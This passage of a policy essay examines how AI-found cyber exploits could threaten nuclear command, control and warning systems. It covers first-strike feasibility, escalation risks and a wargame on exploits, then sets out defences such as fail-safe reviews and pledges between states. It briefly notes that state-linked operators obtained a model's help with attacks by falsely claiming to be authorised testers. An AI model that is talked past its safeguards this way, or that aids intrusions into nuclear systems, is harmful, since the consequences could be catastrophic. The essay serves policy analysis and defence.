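But an attacker may not need hacking for this. In the essay's scenario, missiles fired from submarines near the coast arrive in about ten minutes, while leaders need at least fifteen to assess the attack and respond, so the silos would be lost even without a cyberattack. A cyber delay would matter more against a state that had the full half hour of an intercontinental missile's flight. Even then, it wouldn't stop that state's submarines already at sea from retaliating later. The essay itself describes disrupting launch on warning as necessary but not sufficient for a disarming strike.

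According to the essay, AI would help most directly with the cyber part of such an attack, but that part is also the hardest to guarantee. An attempted hack could ruin the strike it was meant to support. If the defenders notice an intruder, they may raise their alert level. Submarines then leave port and missile trucks leave their garrisons, which makes the weapons much harder to find.

An attacker can cause doubt more easily than delay. If a warning computer has shown one attack that wasn't happening, its operators may doubt everything else it shows. Schneider considers cyberattacks that create this doubt the most dangerous kind, partly because warning centres increasingly use algorithms to sort their data and operators can't easily check how an algorithm reached its answer.

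Doubt can make leaders either slower or quicker to act. If they distrust their sensors, they will probably wait for more evidence. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, didn't believe the warning and reported it as a false alarm. His distrust of the computer was fortunate, but in a real attack it would have delayed the Soviet response. If leaders instead doubt they will be able to send an order later, they have a reason to send it sooner.

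Schneider acknowledges that people have so far been very cautious when a nuclear warning might be false. This weakens her claim that corrupted data could easily lead to nuclear use, at least for a single false warning in peacetime. No comparable evidence exists for a government already at war that has stopped trusting several of its systems in one night.

### Could AI make a first strike possible?

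Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive, despite their concern about cyber operations. They point out that an attacker would have to defeat silos, submarines, trucks and command posts at the same time, without having tried it before. The defender can often respond with cheap, simple measures, such as netting over roads or decoy trucks. They cite research by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable second-strike force for at least 20 years.

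They also doubt that leaders would act even if an AI system told them it had found every enemy weapon. A president would have to trust the system enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons. For several years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it didn't attack the Soviet Union.

The same blogger, writing as Govind Pimpale, makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If it costs $10 million to shoot down a missile that cost $1 million, the defence can never keep up. If AI did most of the design and engineering, an interceptor might cost $100,000, which would give the defence the advantage. By the mid-2030s, a country with a large lead in AI could then afford thousands of interceptors and enough satellites to search the oceans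 for submarines.

US missile defenses are far from able to stop a large nuclear attack. According to the earlier essay, the United States has 44 interceptors that hit 55% of the time. If each had its own target, they would stop about 24 warheads, a small fraction of what a single submarine can carry. Winter-Levy mentions plans to spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

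The expected fall in costs also looks too optimistic. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48% on research and development, 21 to 22% on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51% on building and launching rockets. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, a rocket would still cost a third to a half of what it does now. To reach the tenth that Pimpale forecasts, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching by roughly 70 to 80%, and much of that cost is materials and manual work. Pimpale does expect larger savings on military equipment, where paperwork and security rules add to the price.

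The two sides disagree most about whether the defender could respond in time. Pimpale thinks a country with better AI would develop new weapons faster than its rival could counter them. Winter-Levy replies that many countermeasures don't require advanced AI. He accepts that a sudden jump in AI ability could create a dangerous period before the defender adapted, especially if the defender couldn't see the jump. A defender could see new satellites and interceptors, but not a collection of new exploits or software that makes better use of existing intelligence.

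Hacking is secondary in both arguments. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack launch-on-warning systems outright, but says that AI like Anthropic's Mythos could find flaws to "confuse, delay, or reduce confidence". Those effects would help an attacker who could already neutralize the submarines. Nobody has publicly shown how to do that, so for now better hacking doesn't make a disarming strike feasible.

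### Escalation without a successful attack

A cyber operation could lead to nuclear war even if it isn't aimed at nuclear forces. One way is through entanglement, the use of the same equipment for conventional and nuclear operations. Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting a conventional war, and one hacks a satellite network to stop the other from aiming conventional missiles. If the same network also warns of nuclear attack, the victim loses part of its nuclear warning and can't know that the attacker cared only about the conventional missiles.

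James Acton, a nuclear specialist whom Schneider quotes, argues that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, both sides would have strong reasons to attack systems of this kind. American officials might be as likely as Chinese or Russian officials to misread such an attack.

Spying can cause the same mistake in peacetime. A state may enter a rival's command network for a defensive reason, to learn whether the rival is planning an attack, but the defenders who find the intruder can't tell its purpose. In 2016 Ben Buchanan called this problem the cybersecurity dilemma.

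A state also can't deter a rival by revealing an exploit, as it might by parading its missiles, because the rival would repair the flaw. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. Suppose one state secretly believes it can stop its rival's missiles from launching, while the rival believes its missiles work. In a crisis, neither has much reason to back down, because each thinks it has the stronger position.

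The exploit might also stop working at any time, for example after a routine software update. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) explains that the state holding the exploit therefore has a reason to use it while it still works, and perhaps to follow with air or missile attacks on the rival's nuclear forces.

A state that fears such an attack can protect its ability to retaliate by launching earlier. The United States has traditionally been reluctant to do this. Under a 1981 presidential directive, it would not rely on launching missiles on warning, and in 1997 a White House official said that the policy was to confirm nuclear explosions before retaliating. In the earlier essay, pimpale judges that this is probably still the practice, although American policy permits launch on warning.

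Russia and China seem to be moving toward earlier launch. In 2024 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia might use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable information that a massive air and space attack had crossed its border. A Chinese military document describes launching after China has confirmed an enemy launch but before the warheads arrive. China is reportedly making this change partly because it fears an American first strike. Reports that AI can find flaws in command systems would give both governments another reason to rely on early launch, though neither policy was a response to AI. Relying on early launch would make a false warning more dangerous, because there would be less time to discover the mistake.

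Smaller nuclear states may feel this pressure more strongly. A 2022 North Korean law allows nuclear use if the government judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is about to happen. Schneider thinks such a state might strike first if it became only slightly more worried about its command system.

Another response is to let commanders, or even machines, launch without an order from the top. Schwartz and Horowitz found that this might also appeal to a government that wants to frighten its rivals. They asked British members of Parliament and the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO with nuclear weapons. In all three experiments they found some evidence, which they call somewhat inconsistent, that people took the threat more seriously or were more willing to give in to it when an automated system would carry it out. Members of the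 public, but not the politicians, also thought automation would make an accidental launch more likely.

### The wargame

During the Cold War Ashton Carter, who later became US defence secretary, warned that a superpower might seriously consider striking first if it feared enough for its command system. There are no real cases to check this against, so Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer tested it with a wargame. They ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. Most players were senior professionals, 71% were American, and about 16% said they had nuclear expertise.

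Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and took over the region. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. The teams discussed each scenario and wrote a plan, which could include anything from diplomacy to nuclear attack.

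The researchers randomly gave each team one of four sets of facts. Some teams learned that they had an exploit with a high probability of cutting off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Others learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. A third group learned that both sides had one, and a control group learned that neither did.

| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
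|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Chose nuclear attack, first scenario | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chose nuclear attack, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Only teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons. If Carter's fear were right, the vulnerable teams should have been the quickest to use them. Among teams that had a vulnerability and no exploit, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Several explained that they weren't sure their own weapons would work.

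Teams with an exploit were eager to use it. In the first scenario, 45% of teams with an exploit and no vulnerability attacked the neighbour's nuclear command system, and in the second, 82% did. Many teams also planned air strikes or special forces raids on the neighbour's nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in one's own exploits is more dangerous than fear of the other side's exploits.

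Many teams tried to compensate for the vulnerability of their command systems by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or automating the launch, which created another danger. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a hacker who wanted only to disrupt communications could start a nuclear war.

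Few teams chose nuclear attack. If the researchers divided the teams about evenly, the 21% was roughly six teams and the 11% roughly three, so the difference between those two groups could easily be chance. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is harder to attribute to chance. If exploits made no difference and half the teams had one, the probability that all nine teams choosing nuclear attack had an exploit would be 0.5⁹, or about 1 in 500.

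The researchers deliberately made the exploit in the game much better than a real one is likely to be. They thought such a weapon would be possible only against a highly centralised system with very few backups, but they wanted to know whether even an extreme case would change what people did. This strengthens the finding that players didn't strike first when they faced an almost perfect exploit, since real leaders facing a doubtful one would have less reason to. But it weakens the evidence from players who relied on their own exploit, because they had a card that listed a high probability of success, and no honest adviser could promise a president that.

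The teams also had no live opponent to retaliate, repair the flaw or move submarines out to sea. The players knew that nobody would die, and the two scenarios took about three hours in total. The percentages therefore can't serve as forecasts of what governments would do. The comparison between groups is more informative, since all the teams played under the same artificial conditions.

### What AI adds to these older dangers

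None of these arguments depends on AI, and some obstacles to a disarming attack remain however capable AI becomes. An attacker still can't rehearse on the real command system, submarines can retaliate after a delay, and a leader has to decide whether to take the risk. AI matters more for the dangers that don't require a successful attack.

AI could greatly increase the number of intrusions. If each one had a 1% chance of causing a nuclear crisis because the victim found and misread it, ten intrusions would carry about a 10% chance of at least one crisis, and fifty about 39%. The 1% figure is invented, and the risk per intrusion might fall as governments got used to finding intruders. Schneider summarises a large body of research in which cyber operations rarely made crises more violent and sometimes calmed them. But that research mostly covers ordinary targets, and a government may react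 differently to an intruder in its nuclear command system.

Faster cyber operations would have mixed effects on nuclear deterrence. When an exploit takes years to prepare, a state has to decide long before a crisis whether it wants one. If AI can prepare part of an attack in days, leaders might receive a new and barely tested option during the crisis itself. Defenders who use AI to fix flaws quickly will also shorten the life of each exploit, which makes attackers more tempted to use it while it still works. But a state that expects to find a replacement within a week has less reason to hurry.

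More states, and perhaps some criminal groups, will be able to attempt such operations. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that classic theories of nuclear stability assume two rivals who deter each other, and that the spread of new technologies to more states calls this assumption into question. If a third country broke into an American warning system during a crisis with China, Washington might blame Beijing. This could happen even if the intruder had no nuclear weapons and no wish to start a war.

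AI may also change what leaders believe about their own exploits, and those beliefs were what mattered in the wargame. A leader who took the viral claim about Mythos and America's classified systems literally might expect far too much from a cyber attack on a rival, and the rival might delegate launch authority out of fear.

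## What can governments do to reduce the danger?

Governments can reduce the danger most by designing command systems so that one successful intrusion can't block or forge a launch order. This works whether the intruder used an AI-built exploit or a bribed technician. The other measures make particular stages of an attack harder, but most of them either only delay attackers or need a rival's cooperation.

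| Measure | What it makes harder for an attacker | Main cost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate links with different software | Using one flaw to cut every route | More systems to build, staff and patch | Exists in part |
| Fail-safe reviews | Using a weakness that the owner hasn't noticed | Repairing what the review finds | The United States has held two |
| Limits on data sales | Identifying staff to recruit | Checks on buyers and contracts | In force in the United States |
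| Restricted access to AI models | Finding flaws and building exploits | Some defenders lose access too | Mostly left to the companies |
| A pledge not to hack nuclear command systems | Justifying the operation at home | Giving up useful spying and sabotage | Only proposed |

### Designing for a break-in

Nuclear states have long had to protect overwhelming force that a few people control. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) sorts their safeguards into three types. Integrity of command means that forces act only on genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force an attacker can reach through one compromised part. Soundness of command means that the orders themselves are checked, for example by requiring a second person to agree. Torges wants armies to adopt these safeguards for autonomous weapons, but the three types are also a good way to sort defences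 against hackers.

The integrity of command depends mainly on authentication. In a typical modern scheme, the sender's equipment calculates a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver's equipment repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed a single letter, the two codes won't match. AI doesn't help an attacker guess the key. A common key length allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so a computer trying a trillion a second would need around ten billion billion years to try them all.

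An attacker would therefore try to steal the key, as the Soviets did through John Walker, or take over the computer that checks the code and make it accept anything. Designers can make a takeover harder by running the check on a small separate device that does nothing else. But authentication can't get a blocked order through or stop a president from giving a genuine order because of a false warning.

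Containment means planning on the assumption that an attacker will get in somewhere. One method is a data diode, hardware that physically lets information flow in only one direction. A warning centre could use one to send data to a less protected network without letting intruders there use the link to reach the centre. A diode can't protect links that have to carry traffic both ways, and it doesn't check whether the data are true.

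Another method is to divide a computer into compartments and prove mathematically that software in one can't interfere with the others. DARPA tried this on an unmanned helicopter in 2015 and let a team of professional hackers start inside one compartment. They couldn't break out of it or disrupt the flight. But the proof for the 10,000-line operating-system core mentioned earlier took roughly 20 person-years, so the method is practical for a device that checks launch codes but not for a whole command network.

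Containment also means avoiding a flaw that all the links share. In the earlier example of five links, using different software in each link cut the chance of losing all five from 13% to 3%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because programmers who work separately still make similar mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently to the same specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain. Such shared mistakes could be even more common among contractors who now use the same AI model to write their software.

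Using several different programs also means more maintenance, and a spy who only wants to read messages needs a flaw in just one of them. The variety is justified on the routes that carry launch orders, where losing every route at once would be a catastrophe, but much less so for a payroll system.

The safest backup is a link that depends on very little software, such as a voice radio over which one officer reads an order and another checks it against printed codes. An enemy can jam the radio or destroy it, but a software flaw elsewhere in the system won't disable it. The United States still has old equipment with some of this independence. Keeping part of it after modernisation would require spare parts and trained crews, and the government will be tempted to save money by retiring it.

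Torges expects governments to invest willingly in integrity and containment, because both protect the commander's control. Commanders often resist soundness of command because it limits them, and it usually requires their agreement. In the United States, the president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Requiring a second person's consent would give some protection against a mad order, but both people might believe a false attack that hackers had put on the warning screens.

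Giving officials more time to discover that a warning is false would be a better protection. *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary from the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, recommends de-alerting, which means changing how forces are kept ready so that a launch takes longer. The disadvantage is that a real attack might destroy de-alerted missiles in their silos before they could be launched. A country with submarines at sea can accept that risk more easily than one that relies on silos.

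### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent check of a country's safeguards against the unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. It can find weaknesses early enough for engineers to repair them. According to Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, the United States is the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states publicly known to have held such reviews, and it has held two.

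The first nuclear failsafe review ran from 1990 to 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*, credits it with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. Little about these steps is public, but Berghofer found evidence of at least one result. In the late 1990s, the Navy added coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines.

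Congress ordered the second review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. The review covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack, according to *Failsafe Review* (2022), a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the American non-profit that campaigned for the review. One aim was to prevent a false warning from leading to nuclear use. The review's scope includes most of the systems a hacker might attack, though not necessarily the contractors' own networks.

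The review's findings are secret. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* says that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet received one, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative is more likely to know because it helped Congress draft the requirement for the review. Berghofer also noted that the Trump administration had said nothing publicly about carrying out the recommendations. Outsiders can't tell whether the review found serious cyber weaknesses or whether anyone has repaired them.

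Thirty years passed between the two reviews, which is far too long when AI models' ability to find flaws can change within months. American law also requires a classified assessment every year, and Breaking Defense reports that one such assessment worried members of Congress. Strategic Command had separately asked for a classified review of NC3 systems by 2019. These checks are frequent enough to keep up with new models, but only if the assessors use the models and somebody pays for the repairs.

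The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls for new reviews, designed with AI in mind, in every nuclear-armed state. Past reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but the article argues that neither may be true of AI. It also argues that keeping a human in charge of the launch decision isn't enough if that person relies on intelligence and warnings that AI has processed.

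The argument is mainly about AI that governments install themselves, but an intruder could make the same problem worse by corrupting the data it uses. The European Leadership Network commentary suggests that reviewers test for this and check that people can still interrupt an automated process. Reviewers could also have a current AI model search the command system's actual code for vulnerabilities, and repeat the search whenever a much better model appears.

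A review costs little compared with the $154 billion that the United States plans to spend on NC3 over ten years, and it needs no treaty or inspections. But a government can ignore the results without the public ever knowing. Congress could require regular reviews and progress reports through the annual defence authorisation act, though as of 17 November 2026 it still had to negotiate and pass the act for fiscal year 2027. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain, because the parties disagreed about defence spending and Iran, and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

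Other nuclear states vary in how much they disclose about their controls. French law describes one chain of people that carries out nuclear orders and a separate chain that handles security, and the government reports to parliament on these controls. In Britain, a secretive group in the Ministry of Defence appears to monitor the vulnerability of the nuclear deterrent, but Berghofer found only one recent parliamentary discussion of the subject. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has held workshops on fail-safe reviews with experts and officials from Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan, but its list doesn't include Russia.

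In February, the European Leadership Network (2026) urged the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) to consider a joint statement at the treaty's April review conference in support of fail-safe measures. A commentary it published in July still called on the five to develop a common agenda on human control and on warning systems that use AI.

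### Protecting the people who work on the system

Two American measures make it harder for a rival to buy information about staff. A 2024 law forbids data brokers to sell sensitive personal data about Americans to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 also restricts such sales, and adds Cuba and Venezuela. For data about most people, the rule applies only to large datasets, such as the health records of more than 10,000 people or the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices. But it applies to datasets of any size that a seller markets as being about current government staff and contractors, including the military, or those who left within the past two years. It also applies to any amount of location data from a list of sensitive government sites.

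The rule would cover much of what Duke University researchers bought in 2023, when brokers sold them small files on named service members. But the researchers used an internet connection in Singapore, which isn't on the list of restricted countries. The rule is meant to close that gap by making American brokers ban resale to those countries in their contracts with other foreign buyers. An intelligence service could still use a false company to sign the contract and then break it, and the broker may never find out.

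The rules can't recover data that brokers have already sold or the background-check records that hackers stole in 2015, and they don't restrict what employees post online. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative and concluded that AI and commercial data create new ways to attack the people responsible for nuclear security. Phones are a continuing problem. According to the report, a phone can exchange as many as 200 data fields with a mobile phone mast, and some of this information may later be on sale. A military can ban phones from a command post, but its staff will still use them at home.

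Data limits make it harder to list possible recruits but don't prevent it. They also don't affect volunteers, who made up most known American spies.

Helping staff in trouble could reduce both recruitment and volunteering, because a person with manageable debts or treated depression has less reason to accept a stranger's offer. But personnel reliability programmes can remove people from nuclear duties for the same problems, which may discourage them from seeking help. Under the Brandon Act, which Congress passed in 2021, American service members can ask a supervisor to refer them for a mental health evaluation without giving a reason. Nuclear commanders could also promise that a temporary removal won't damage someone's career.

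After the 2014 cheating scandal among missile crews, the Air Force found that officers had cheated partly because they believed only perfect scores would get them promoted. It replaced graded proficiency tests with pass-or-fail ones and offered launch officers extra pay. The changes were meant to improve morale, and there is no good evidence on whether such support prevents spying. But it costs little and is worth providing for the crews' own sake, which is hard to say of more surveillance.

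### Access to the most capable models

Restrictions on AI models affect an attacker's ability to find flaws and build exploits. So far, companies have made most of the decisions about these restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra. Filters on public models stop many overt requests for help with an attack, but the Chinese operators Anthropic caught in 2025 got Claude's help by claiming to be authorised security testers.

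In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" involving the AI industry. Two days later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that companies must be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). A clearinghouse can help pass on warnings about flaws, but it can't keep a model away from a foreign government.

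Restrictions on access also stop working once an equally capable open-weight model exists. Anyone can download such a model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average, while Britain's AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight months. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so a lag of three to eight months would put an open-weight equivalent between July and December.

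It may take longer, because Epoch also estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. Adding those seven months moves the range to February through July 2027. Both lag estimates measure general ability and are about a year old, so the dates are rough. Even the later dates would leave far too little time for the owners of nuclear command systems, who may need years to install and certify repairs.

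The delay is still useful if the right defenders use it. The companies that write software for NC3 need early access to restricted models as much as banks and browser makers do, and a government can require this in its contracts. It also has a reason to help AI companies protect their models, since a rival that stole one could use it for attacks without waiting.

### Agreements between states

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement applies only to a country's own launch decision, so it doesn't cover cyber attacks. Human control also doesn't help a leader who sees a false warning or can't get an order through.

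Pranay Vaddi, a senior arms control official in the Biden White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he wouldn't call it an agreement, because the American and Chinese governments put the same sentence into their separate accounts of a meeting. He still counts it as a win by the standards of arms control between the two countries. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear weapons, adds in the same discussion that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. The United States had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France adopted their own versions later that year.

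States could address the cyber threat directly by pledging to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed such an agreement in 2014. It would be in both sides' interest, because an intruder in a warning system could start a war that neither government wanted. However, there are three obstacles to an agreement.

Inspectors can't count exploits the way they count missiles. To show that it held none, a state would have to open its intelligence agencies to its rival. A victim might discover a break-in but struggle to prove who was responsible. A pledge would still have some effect without inspections, since an intelligence chief who wanted to break it would have to persuade the government to risk being caught.

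Entanglement is a harder problem. A pledge that covered every satellite carrying both conventional and nuclear messages would protect much of the other side's conventional forces, and few militaries would accept that. A narrower pledge would require each state to say which of its systems are nuclear, and so give its enemies a list of targets. States could start with systems that everyone already knows about, such as early-warning satellites and large ground radars.

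Some governments also want to keep the option of attack. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before launch. A 2014 memo between the heads of the Army and Navy recommended them as part of missile defence. A state that hoped to disable North Korean missiles this way might sign a pledge with Russia and China, but it wouldn't make the same promise to North Korea.

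A duty to report interference would be easier for governments to accept than a ban. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems or related communications, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. Each side has to report only what happens on its own systems, so neither needs to inspect the other's. A similar agreement between the United States and China could help if a third country broke into a warning system during a crisis. However, the victim would have to admit a weakness, so it might prefer not to report the break-in, even in a crisis.

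UN diplomacy has produced only voluntary rules. In 2015 the General Assembly called on states to follow a set of cyber norms, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. The norms don't mention nuclear command. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia were among those voting against it. The resolution calls for human control and oversight, so it too is mainly about AI that nuclear states adopt themselves.

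The Rome Declaration, which Nobel laureates and other public figures adopted in July 2026, does not bind any government. It calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and for fail-safe reviews to make nuclear forces less vulnerable to manipulation by AI. The reviews come closer than the treaty to addressing the danger from hackers.

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could let US officials ask China about an intrusion before deciding what it meant. It will be much more useful if the two governments agree beforehand that interference with nuclear warning or command systems counts as an incident, and test the line regularly, as the European Leadership Network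 recommends for crisis hotlines.
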